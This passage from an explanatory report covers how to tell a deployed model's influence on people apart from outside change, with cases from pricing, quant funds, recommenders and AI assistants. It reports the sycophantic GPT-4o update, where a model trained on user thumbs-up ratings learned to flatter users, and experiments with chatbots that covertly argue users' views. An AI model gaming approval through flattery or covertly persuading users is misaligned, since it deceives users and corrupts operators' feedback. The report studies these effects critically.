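|---|---|---|---|
| Look at similar regions that kept a steady price | Sales fell there too | Sales held up | Sales held up, unless rivals cut prices there too |
| Compare new and returning customers | Both buy less | Mainly returning customers buy less | Both buy less |
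| Change prices at random and watch rivals | No response | No response | Rivals' prices follow |
| Hold the price steady for some weeks | Sales stay low | Those who were waiting return | Sales recover only if rivals raise their prices |

The comparison with steady-price regions is usually the most useful, but the team has to set those regions aside in advance as a holdout. The comparison of customers is weaker, because new customers may have read about the discounts elsewhere.

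Before a price trial, the team should list the demand curves that fit its records about equally well and test a price where they disagree. The lamp shop's two curves both predict 20 sales at $10, but at $13 they predict 14 and 17. The team should choose its trial prices at random, then check whether rivals' prices changed at the same time. If rivals' prices often did, the team's estimate of price sensitivity is probably too low, and it should include those prices in the calculation.

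The length of the trial also affects the estimate. A one-day trial mostly measures how customers respond before rivals react, while a trial of several months includes the rivals' reaction. In the example from Hansen and colleagues, the two estimates could be 0.09 and 0.03 units of lost sales for the same price rise. The short trial is better for estimating how much of a past fall in sales came directly from the firm's own price, and the long one is better for predicting the effect of a permanent price change.

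## Trading models: when many models move the same market

Unlike a pricing team, which can usually look up its rivals' prices, an investment fund can't see what its rivals hold, even though their trades move the prices its model tries to predict. Funds with similar models tend to buy the same shares, which traders call crowding. When some of them sell, the others lose money. For a small fund this drift is environmental, but a fund with an unusual model would have avoided it. Whoever monitors the model therefore needs to know how many other funds use a similar one.

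### Reflexivity

In finance, beliefs and models have long changed what they describe. The investor George Soros calls this reflexivity. People in a market try to understand it, and they also act to change their position in it. *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013) describes his theory as two feedback loops that connect these activities.

Suppose investors wrongly believe that a company has excellent prospects. They buy its shares, and the price rises. The company can then raise money cheaply and expand, so its prospects really do improve. If investors lose faith, the reverse happens.

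Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, accepts that this is partly obvious, but argues that economists ignored it because they wanted universal laws like Newton's. He also says, in a passage quoted by the blog Athenarium, that markets may move away from equilibrium as easily as towards it. Feedback alone doesn't imply that. In the toy example from *Performative Prediction*, the model influenced the outcome, yet both settled at about 76.7%. Reflexivity is a good reason to look for feedback, but a monitor also has to measure how strong the feedback is.

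### The option-pricing formula

An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price within a set time. The Black–Scholes–Merton formula calculates what an option should cost from the share's price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price varies). According to MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003), the market in options was tiny in 1970. By 1987 the economist Stephen Ross was calling option theory the most successful theory in economics, judged by how well it explained the data.

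MacKenzie and Millo argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the formula came to fit market prices because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to look for profits, rather than because it described a pattern that already existed. A trader who saw an option selling above the formula's price could sell it and offset the risk by trading the share. If enough traders did this, the option's price fell towards the formula's. A comparison of the formula with market prices would then have shown a good fit, partly because traders were using the formula. As at any stable point, the fit was poor evidence that the formula would be right if people stopped using it.

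In October 1987 share prices fell by about 20% in a day. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide* describes how investors then began to expect crashes, and option prices stopped fitting the original formula. Suppose a share costs $100, its volatility is 20% a year and the interest rate is zero. Under the formula, the right to sell the share for $80 in three months is worth about 4 cents. If traders who fear a crash pay 40 cents, the formula gives that price only if volatility is 30%. The formula assumes a single volatility for the share, but different options on it then imply different volatilities, a pattern called the volatility skew.

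The traders' use of the formula was therefore not enough to keep prices close to the formula's once their beliefs about crashes changed. It is harder to say how much of the earlier fit came from that use, because there was no comparable exchange whose traders lacked the formula. MacKenzie and Millo themselves say that the influence of economic theory has limits.

### The losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful American hedge funds suffered record losses. They used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the two sides were about equal in value, a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected these funds. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month.

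Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, couldn't see any fund's positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it gives share i a weight of

ω_i = −(1/N)(R_i − R_m)

where N is the number of shares, R_i is the share's return on the previous day and R_m is the average return of all the shares. The strategy buys the previous day's losers and sells short its winners, so it profits when prices rebound. Its returns that week were:

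| Date | $2 of positions per $1 of capital | $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Leverage is the ratio of a fund's positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short, to its capital. Khandani and Lo considered 8 to 1 realistic for such funds. The three-day loss was a 7.6-standard-deviation event based on the strategy's volatility in 2006, and a loss that large should practically never happen.

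No news explained the strategy's losses. Share indexes in America and abroad rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, and other markets moved little. The American index fell by almost 3% on the Thursday, but the strategy had already lost heavily by then. The version with less leverage lost only 0.43% over the whole week.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its portfolio quickly. Its sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the shares they had sold short. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, some because their lenders' limits forced them to, which moved prices further. By Friday the selling had ended, or new buyers had spotted bargains, and prices rebounded.

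Cutting positions made part of a temporary loss permanent. A fund that started Tuesday with $100 and held $8 of positions per dollar of capital lost about $27 in three days. It regained almost $24 on Friday if it kept its positions unchanged, but only $12 if it halved them on Thursday evening.

The funds held similar portfolios because they had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also used standard risk models from a few suppliers, such as MSCI/Barra and Northfield. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. The numbers have nothing to do with the companies' prospects, but if one large fund abandons the strategy quickly, every other fund that uses it loses money. A model can therefore fail because other funds use it, even if its assessments of the companies are as accurate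 as before.

A slower drift had led up to this. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into funds of this kind. To match its 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have had to raise its leverage from 2 to almost 9. Crowding was probably one cause of the decline, but Khandani and Lo also list better trading technology and calmer markets.

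### How much outsiders could infer

The rebound is the best evidence for forced selling. Bad news about the companies would have changed prices for longer than three days. Russia's default in August 1998 forced many bond funds to sell, yet the same simulated strategy was hardly affected. By 2007, more firms ran both bond and share strategies, so losses on one could force sales of the other.

In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for signs of the selling in trading records. They ranked companies from 1 to 10 on each of five measures that funds commonly use, such as accounting value relative to share price. For each day they then fitted

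TO_i = γ + Σ δ_f |D_if − 5.5| + error

TO_i is the fraction of company i's shares that changed hands, D_if is its rank on measure f, and γ and δ_f are estimated from the data. A fund that uses a measure buys shares at one end of the ranking and sells short those at the other, so closing its positions increases trading at both ends. In early August, the ranks explained more than 10% of the differences in trading across companies. They explained more than 5% in the last three months of the sample, a level they had never reached before July. This test needs only public data, so a fund could run it routinely to detect when crowded trades are being closed.

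A simulation on the same records of a strategy that traded every five minutes also revealed one burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. On 8 August the strategy lost an average of 0.19% per trade, about 12 times the standard deviation of its daily averages in July. Khandani and Lo infer that the fast traders who normally take the other side of such sales had withdrawn, so each sale moved prices further.

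They call all these conclusions "indirect, tentative, and speculative". They couldn't tell whether one firm sold to cover mortgage losses or several managers separately decided to reduce risk. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those people may not have understood the wider situation, since each saw only part of it. The case for forced selling is strong because the rebound, the trading records and the calm in other markets all fit it, but what started the selling remains unknown.

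### Trading signals before and after publication

A trading signal is a measurable feature of companies that has predicted their share returns. Signals usually earn less after researchers publish them, and there are at least two reasons. The original result may have been partly luck, since researchers who test many patterns will find some that fit past data by chance. Traders may also have read the research and reduced the profit by competing for it.

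McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication dates to separate these causes. They collected 97 signals from 80 studies and, for most of them, simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best values and selling short the fifth with the worst. The average monthly returns were:

| Period | Monthly return |
|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.582% |
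| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

The periods contain different mixes of signals, so the researchers also compared each signal with its own past. By that measure, returns were 26% lower after the sample ended and 58% lower after publication. The effect of luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends, so luck can explain at most the 26% drop. Part of that drop may also come from traders who learned of a signal from drafts before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a lower bound on the effect of traders who learned from the research.

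The world was changing too, and trading was becoming cheaper. But journals published the signals in different years, so McLean and Pontiff could compare published and unpublished signals in the same month. In this comparison, the declines are 0.179 and 0.310 percentage points, or 31% and 53% of the original return. The part of the decline that publication could explain shrinks from 32 to about 23 percentage points.

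Other evidence suggests that traders reacted. After publication, trading and short selling increased in the shares concerned. A signal's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published signals, and less closely with those of signals not yet published. Luck in the original sample wouldn't cause either change.

The split still assumes that patterns don't fade by themselves as the economy changes, which is hard to check. Publication came on average 56 months after the sample ended, so the months after publication are also the furthest from the original data, and some of any such fading would look like an effect of publication. Signals that a computer finds by searching 29,000 accounting ratios also keep only about half of their returns after the original sample, much like those in journals, although no journal article drew attention to them.

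*Why and how systematic strategies decay* examines how far each signal's return fell relative to its risk. Publication year alone explains 30% of the differences between signals, but this finding fits both explanations, because later researchers may have tested more patterns and later traders may have reacted faster. The other important variables relate to overfitting. Traders' reactions probably cause part of the decline, but 32 points is a much less secure estimate of that part than it first appears.

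### Events that trigger other events

Some researchers try to measure feedback from the timing of trades or price changes alone. They use the Hawkes model, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − t_i)

Here μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news, and the sum runs over all past events, at times t_i. The function φ describes how much an event raises the later rate and how quickly this effect fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

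Suppose 10 events a minute have outside causes and n = 0.8. Those 10 trigger 8 more, which trigger 6.4, and so on. The total is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 events a minute, of which 40 are internal. If n reached 1, each event would trigger one more on average, and the total would grow without limit.

Filimonov and Sornette fitted this model to American market data from 1998 to 2010 in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012). They used windows of 10 to 30 minutes, which left less time for outside conditions to change. The branching ratio rose over the period, and they report that increased trading activity did not cause the rise. This would mean a growing share of market activity was a response to earlier activity.

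Their next paper, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), shows that the estimate of n is too high if the outside rate changes and the analyst assumes it is constant. The estimate can be close to 1 when the true value is 0.

In a Hawkes model with short-lived effects, the variance of the number of events per minute, divided by the average, is about 1/(1 − n)², which is 25 when n = 0.8. Suppose instead that no event triggers any other, but news makes half of the minutes busy, with 85 events on average, and leaves the rest quiet, with 15. The average is then 50 and the variance is 50 + 35² = 1,275, so the ratio is 25.5. An analyst who used the formula would estimate n at 0.80 and wrongly conclude that 40 of every 50 events were triggered by other events.

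Short windows reduce this error but can't remove it, because news can change the outside rate within seconds. Even a correct branching ratio doesn't identify whose models are responsible. One investor who splits a large order into hundreds of small ones produces a cluster of trades that looks like many people reacting to each other.

### AI trading

Regulators now worry that AI could make crowding worse. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* attributes this risk to shared models and data, but also reports that AI could instead reduce herding through better risk management and more personalised strategies.

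Jakubowski's *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (2026) reported a warning from the Bank of England that firms were already deploying AI in trading. Later the same month, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) described the Bank's plans to use scenarios and simulations to study herding that could deepen a sell-off. In July, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee noted that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). The combination of herding and leverage is worth taking seriously because, in August 2007, leverage forced holders of similar portfolios to sell. These warnings describe a mechanism but don't measure how similar AI traders' positions are.

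Simulations can test whether copies of one model make the same trades, but the result may depend on the instructions the copies receive, as it did for language models that set retail prices. Sharing a model also matters less if each firm gives it different data and goals. A regulator would learn more from comparing firms' positions than from counting how many use the same supplier.

### What other AI systems share with trading models

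Other AI systems can become crowded in the same way if their makers use shared models or data. Suppose every large news app promotes sensational articles, and publishers respond by writing more of them. A holdout at one app would reveal almost none of this change. The app's developers would correctly conclude that their own model had made little difference, even though the industry's models had together caused the drift.

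Two methods from finance could help. An operator can run a simple public model alongside its own, as Khandani and Lo did with their simulated strategy. If both get worse at once, the cause is less likely to be a fault in the operator's own model. Researchers can also compare markets that adopted similar systems at different times, much as McLean and Pontiff compared signals with different publication dates.

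Attribution is easier in finance than elsewhere because prices are public and change within seconds. Khandani and Lo could therefore date a burst of selling to the minute. A recommender may take months to change people's tastes, and outsiders rarely have its logs.

The profit motive matters even more. When forced selling makes shares too cheap, other investors can profit by buying them, which helps prices recover. Nobody earns a similar profit by restoring readers' old habits, so a quick reversal is a much less reliable test of a recommender's influence.

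Competition also tends to make trading signals self-defeating, because traders who act on a signal use up its profit. Falling returns are therefore a warning sign of crowding. A recommender system may give no such warning, because its feedback loop is often self-fulfilling.

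## AI assistants: separating changed users from changed answers

Conversations with an assistant such as ChatGPT are harder to count than prices or clicks, because people can ask anything, in any words, and each answer affects what they type next. If conversations look different from last year's, the assistant may be answering differently, its users may be asking differently, or different people may be using it.

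### Why assistants are harder to monitor

Free text has no fixed list of features, so a monitor usually needs another model to sort conversations by topic or tone, and an update to that model can look like drift. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem with recorded speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. In YouTube's transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to transcription software that included it. The researchers avoided this problem in their podcast data by transcribing every episode with one fixed model. A monitor should likewise use a single version of its model to classify conversations from the whole period.

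Users also learn, so someone who gets vague answers at first may start to add examples and background, and will then get better answers from the same model. Memory carries earlier conversations into later ones, so two people who send identical words can get different replies. New versions also arrive often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in about a year, so a habit that takes six months to form would span two or three of them.

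The mix of users changes as well. OpenAI observed in the same account that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Existing users may have come to trust the assistant more, newcomers may have wanted different things from it, or newer versions may have prompted such questions, but OpenAI gives no breakdown.

### What each cause looks like in the logs

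| Cause | What the logs would show | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A new version answers differently | Answers change on the release date for everyone who gets it | Replay of both versions on saved conversations |
| Users have learned, or want different things | Opening messages change gradually as people gain experience | Early and late groups in a randomly staggered release |
| New kinds of people have joined | The average changes but most individuals don't | The same users over time |
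| Memory has built up | Answers change for old accounts but not for fresh ones | Replay with and without the stored memory |
| The world has changed | Opening messages change for new and long-standing users at once | People who use other assistants, or none |

Suppose the share of conversations in which people ask an assistant for personal advice has risen from 10% to 22% in a year. People who joined during the year now account for half of all conversations, and they ask for advice in 30% of theirs, compared with 14% for long-standing users. If long-standing users still asked for advice in only 10% of their conversations, the overall share would be 20%, so the newcomers account for 10 points of the 12-point rise.

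Most of the other 2 points may come from users leaving, even though they look like a change in the long-standing users. Suppose half of last year's conversations came from people who have since left, and only 7% of those conversations asked for advice. The rate among the people who stayed must then have been 13% last year. It has since risen by 1 point, which adds only half a point to the total.

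Following the same people avoids this mistake, but many of them drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, and got answers from only 439 of them about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study adjusted statistically for the dropout, but any adjustment relies on assumptions about why people left.

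Outside events can also change the same people. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares comments that the same people posted online before and after ChatGPT's release. This controls for fixed differences between commenters, but an election campaign could still make all of them more partisan.

Comparing long-standing users with newcomers may not separate the assistant's effect on users from changes in the wider world. Suppose each user's share of advice questions rises by one point per month of use, while newcomers always start at 10%. One possible explanation is that users are learning to trust the assistant. Another is that social changes are raising everyone's share by one point a month, while each month's newcomers are naturally one point less inclined to ask for advice than the previous month's, perhaps because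 the assistant is spreading from enthusiasts to the wider public. Both explanations would produce the same logs, because a person's months of use always equal today's date minus the date they joined.

A staggered release shows more clearly how a new version affects what people ask if the operators choose at random who gets it first. Suppose half of the users get it in week 1 and the rest in week 5. Both groups should open their first conversation in week 1 in the same way, because nobody has seen a new answer yet. If the early group opens 16% of its conversations with a request for advice by the end of week 4, and the late group 14%, the new version has changed what people ask. If the gap remains after the late group switches, the early group has probably formed a habit. Opening messages are the best to compare, although even these may follow up an earlier answer if memory is switched on.

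### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

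Users' ratings had influenced the model through reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because the measures OpenAI uses in such tests include the same thumbs-up ratings that it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to get approval through flattery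 will therefore tend to score well on them.

OpenAI's two accounts support some links in the feedback loop much better than others:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings entered the training | OpenAI states this as a fact |
| The ratings made the model more sycophantic | OpenAI thinks this likely, and believes the changes together weakened a reward signal that had held sycophancy in check |
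| Memory made the sycophancy worse | OpenAI saw this in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect |
| Sycophantic answers changed users or their later ratings | None |

The episode was therefore a behaviour change, and a feedback loop through the training data probably contributed to it. Replay would have shown that the answers had changed but not that the ratings were responsible. OpenAI could have tested the ratings' role by training the same update without the new reward signal, but it reports no such test in either account.

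OpenAI also did not know how months of flattery would affect people. In its first account, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. It was researching emotional reliance but did not yet include this in its pre-launch checks. A post on its community forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a study of emotional use of ChatGPT and to a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab on chatbots' psychosocial effects.

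After the episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to try some new versions on volunteers before release. Volunteers may well spot faults that automated tests miss, but they are a poor comparison group for measuring an assistant's influence on its users, because people who sign up for early versions differ from those who don't.

### Words that people picked up from ChatGPT

Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused words such as "delve" and "meticulous". These words also became more common in scientific writing, but authors may have pasted in its text. Yakura and colleagues therefore looked at speech. They collected about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026 and analysed the 824,634 that a filter classed as unscripted conversation.

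For each word, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They chose these from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. From 13 to 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above its control (95% interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 31% in business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts.

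To check whether ChatGPT merely reflected words that were already coming into fashion, the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of its release and found no acceleration at any of them. Some speakers may still have been reading from AI-written notes, since the filter for unscripted speech was only about 90% accurate.

A randomised experiment with 496 people makes direct influence more plausible. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. Random assignment rules out fashion as the cause, but the experiment measured the effect after only minutes, whereas the podcasts cover years.

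Podcasters may also have picked up the words from articles or other people instead of from ChatGPT itself. Non-users can pick up words the same way, so a company that compared them with its users could miss part of ChatGPT's influence.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the control, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample from all categories. By then, many people knew the word as a mark of AI writing and may have avoided it. OpenAI's later models also stopped favouring it, and even removed it when they edited text. The two changes overlapped, so we can't tell from the podcasts how much each contributed. Someone who compared only 2022 with 2026 would see a decline in "delve" and miss the earlier rise that ChatGPT caused.

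### A test for lost diversity

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a longer loop, in which assistants learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from new data. They worry that this could lock a population into a false belief.

In their mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. The assistant gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the assistant's opinion a weight of λ₂. If

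(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

then everyone's estimate fails to settle on the truth, however much evidence they gather. With 200 people and weights of 0.1, the left-hand side is 2, so the group goes wrong. The error comes from double counting, because the assistant's opinion already includes each person's own, but people treat it as independent evidence. Real assistants also learn from sources other than their users, and people can check facts, so the formula doesn't show that real populations are past the threshold.

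For evidence, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree T, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then measured diversity as

D = (log |T| − log E[|T| / |T_uv|]) / log |T|

where |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |T_uv| is the number in the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts u and v. If the tree has a million concepts and each pair lies in a branch of 1,000, D = (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. Unrelated concepts give 1 and identical ones give 0.

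Qiu and colleagues tested whether the trend in diversity changed suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually, so they are unlikely to cause a sudden change on that exact date. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Over the whole year, however, diversity on these subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

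A change in who used the site could also have caused the bends, so the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for their identity. Diversity fell after new versions on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one (p = 0.07).

Even a real bend wouldn't prove that the loop exists. A new version might answer differently, and so lead people to ask about fewer subjects, without having learned anything from earlier users. People can also ask about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs, and the researchers don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations. They call their evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials. Outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, much as Powermeter rearranged search results.

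### Covert and open persuasion

The best long-run evidence on opinions is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

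Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be small because the subject seldom came up rather than because the arguments were weak. It is also hard to distinguish from zero. With three groups of equal size, the standard error would be about 0.04 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce it. The trial is good evidence that covert argument of this kind has no large effect within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that raises the subject itself, or about subjects people discuss with an assistant every day.

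*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models instructed to argue for one side were clearly persuasive, while ordinary informative conversations had no detectable effect.

Open persuasion can be very effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. On British political issues, AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

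The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

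### Whether the effects add up

With repeated conversations, a large effect from one conversation might level off or keep growing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports an earlier experiment, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Suppose someone has a conversation with a 12.9-point effect about the same issue every month, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives from each month to the next. The total then levels off at 12.9/(1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points. But if each conversation also leaves a permanent 1.9 points, the permanent part reaches about 23 points after a year. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, so nobody yet knows which calculation is closer to the truth.

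People may also have few such conversations outside experiments. Participants in the political experiments were paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than studies suggest.

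Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That is a good reason to doubt that assistants have caused huge swings in opinion, but a weaker reason to rule out small ones, which would be almost impossible to see without a comparison group.

Small effects could matter if they all push opinion in the same direction. One percentage point among 500 million users is 5 million people. The chatbot in the eight-week trial argued against whatever each person already believed, so if opinion on the policy were evenly split, its effects would largely cancel out in the national average. An assistant that favoured the same side with everyone would shift the average, even if no user noticed.

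To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point on an evenly split yes-or-no question, a study needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups, far more than most independent researchers can recruit. The operators of an assistant with 500 million weekly users would need about one in 6,000 of them to fill both groups. They would have to survey those people, though, because they can seldom tell from conversation logs what users believe about a policy those users never mention.

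## Choosing a response and recording the grounds

Once a monitor has estimated what caused a drift, the operators have to decide how to respond. A response that suits one cause can make things worse if the drift has a different cause. Retraining the hospital's readmission model makes sense if the new clinic cut readmissions, but not if the phone calls did.

| Finding | Response | Common mistake |
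|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Retrain the model or record a new reference | Training on outcomes that the model has altered |
| The model changed its users | Limit or redesign the influence, or keep it if it helps people | Retraining, which fits the model to its own effects |
| The model's behaviour changed | Roll back, or revalidate the new version | Expecting people's habits to return with the old model |
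| Nobody knows the cause | Hold the model fixed and run an experiment | Moving the reference to silence the alarm |

When the world has changed, whether to retrain the model or record a new reference level depends on whether the model still works. If everyone reads more politics during an election and a news app's recommender still recommends well, its operators only need a new reference level. They should keep the old one and note which model was running when they recorded the new one, because that model influenced what they recorded.

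Some systems are meant to have an influence. The hospital wants its phone calls to prevent readmissions, so it should keep making them and adjust its accuracy figures to account for their effect. The news app's operators might want to weaken their recommender's influence, for example by giving less weight to old clicks. They should test this change on a random group of readers, since it may not work as intended.

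Rolling back is appropriate for an accidental change in behaviour. If the change was intended, the operators should revalidate the new version by repeating the tests they would run before a launch, and then record a new reference for it.

### When the cause is unresolved

Holding means pausing automatic updates and leaving the reference unchanged while an experiment runs. If the system may be harming people, the operators should roll it back first, which will also provide some evidence about the cause.

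Until the cause is known, the hospital can choose a response by comparing the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose it can't tell whether the calls or the clinic cut readmissions from 30% to 22%. Phoning 1,000 patients costs $20,000. If the calls explain the whole fall, stopping them would lead to 80 more readmissions, which at $15,000 each would cost $1.2 million. Continuing the calls is cheaper unless the chance that they explain the fall is below about 1.7%. The hospital can keep phoning most patients and randomise the calls only for those close to the cut-off.

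### Mixed findings

Of the news app's 12-point rise in sensational recommendations, 3 points came from behaviour change, 6 from influence and 3 from the world. About 2 of the 3 points from the world probably came from another year of the old model.

Restoring the old model would immediately remove only the first 3 points, so the operators would also have to change how the recommender uses readers' histories. Only the 1 point that came from outside the system justifies a new reference, so the new reference should be 21% instead of 32%.

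The operators should repair any pipeline faults first, because these distort every other estimate. Next, they should undo any accidental behaviour change, since a rollback is quick and they can use replay to predict its immediate effect. They should leave enough time between steps to measure each one. If they restored the old model, changed the ranking and retrained in the same week, they wouldn't know which step had worked.

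### How automatic retraining can hide influence

Many companies retrain their models on a schedule or whenever accuracy drops. Retraining keeps the predictions accurate, but it can also remove evidence that the model is changing its users.

Makowski and colleagues simulated this with data on credit applicants. In each of ten rounds, the deployed model shifted some of the applicants' features, and the researchers then trained a new model on the shifted data. The retrained model's accuracy was 72.29% in every round, even as the distance between the current and original data grew from 0.107 to 1.255. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 63.4%, which was a clear warning.

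The simulation's design partly explains why accuracy stayed perfectly flat. In each round, every applicant's features shifted by the same amount, so good and bad risks remained as easy to separate as before. The researchers also measured each retrained model's accuracy on its own training data, before the next shift. A model's influence is seldom this uniform in practice, but the simulation shows that accuracy can hold steady while the people a model scores change a great deal.

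Retraining also made the data move further. When the original model was used for all ten rounds, the final distance was 1.067, about 15% less than with retraining. Makowski and colleagues suggest retraining less often where outcomes are hard to obtain, and training a network to compensate for the drift. In the simulation with retraining, their network was more accurate than the retrained model at first (76.0% against 72.3%), but its accuracy fell to 51.6% by the tenth round. It had learned from only one example of drift, and each retraining changed the direction of the drift.

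A company that needs to retrain often can take two inexpensive precautions. It can compare new data with the original reference data as well as with last month's, and it can keep running the first model in the background. Either would have revealed the drift in the simulation, but identifying the cause takes a holdout or an experiment.

### Stable models and optimal models

Retraining can lead to a stable model, one that best fits the data its own deployment produces. An optimal model is the one with the lowest error when each possible model is judged on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D:

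- Stable: θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ. The data stay fixed while the models vary.
- Optimal: θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ. The data change with the model.

As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general. Stability is much easier to check, because the operators can deploy a model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether they get the same model back. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to know how people would respond to every alternative model.

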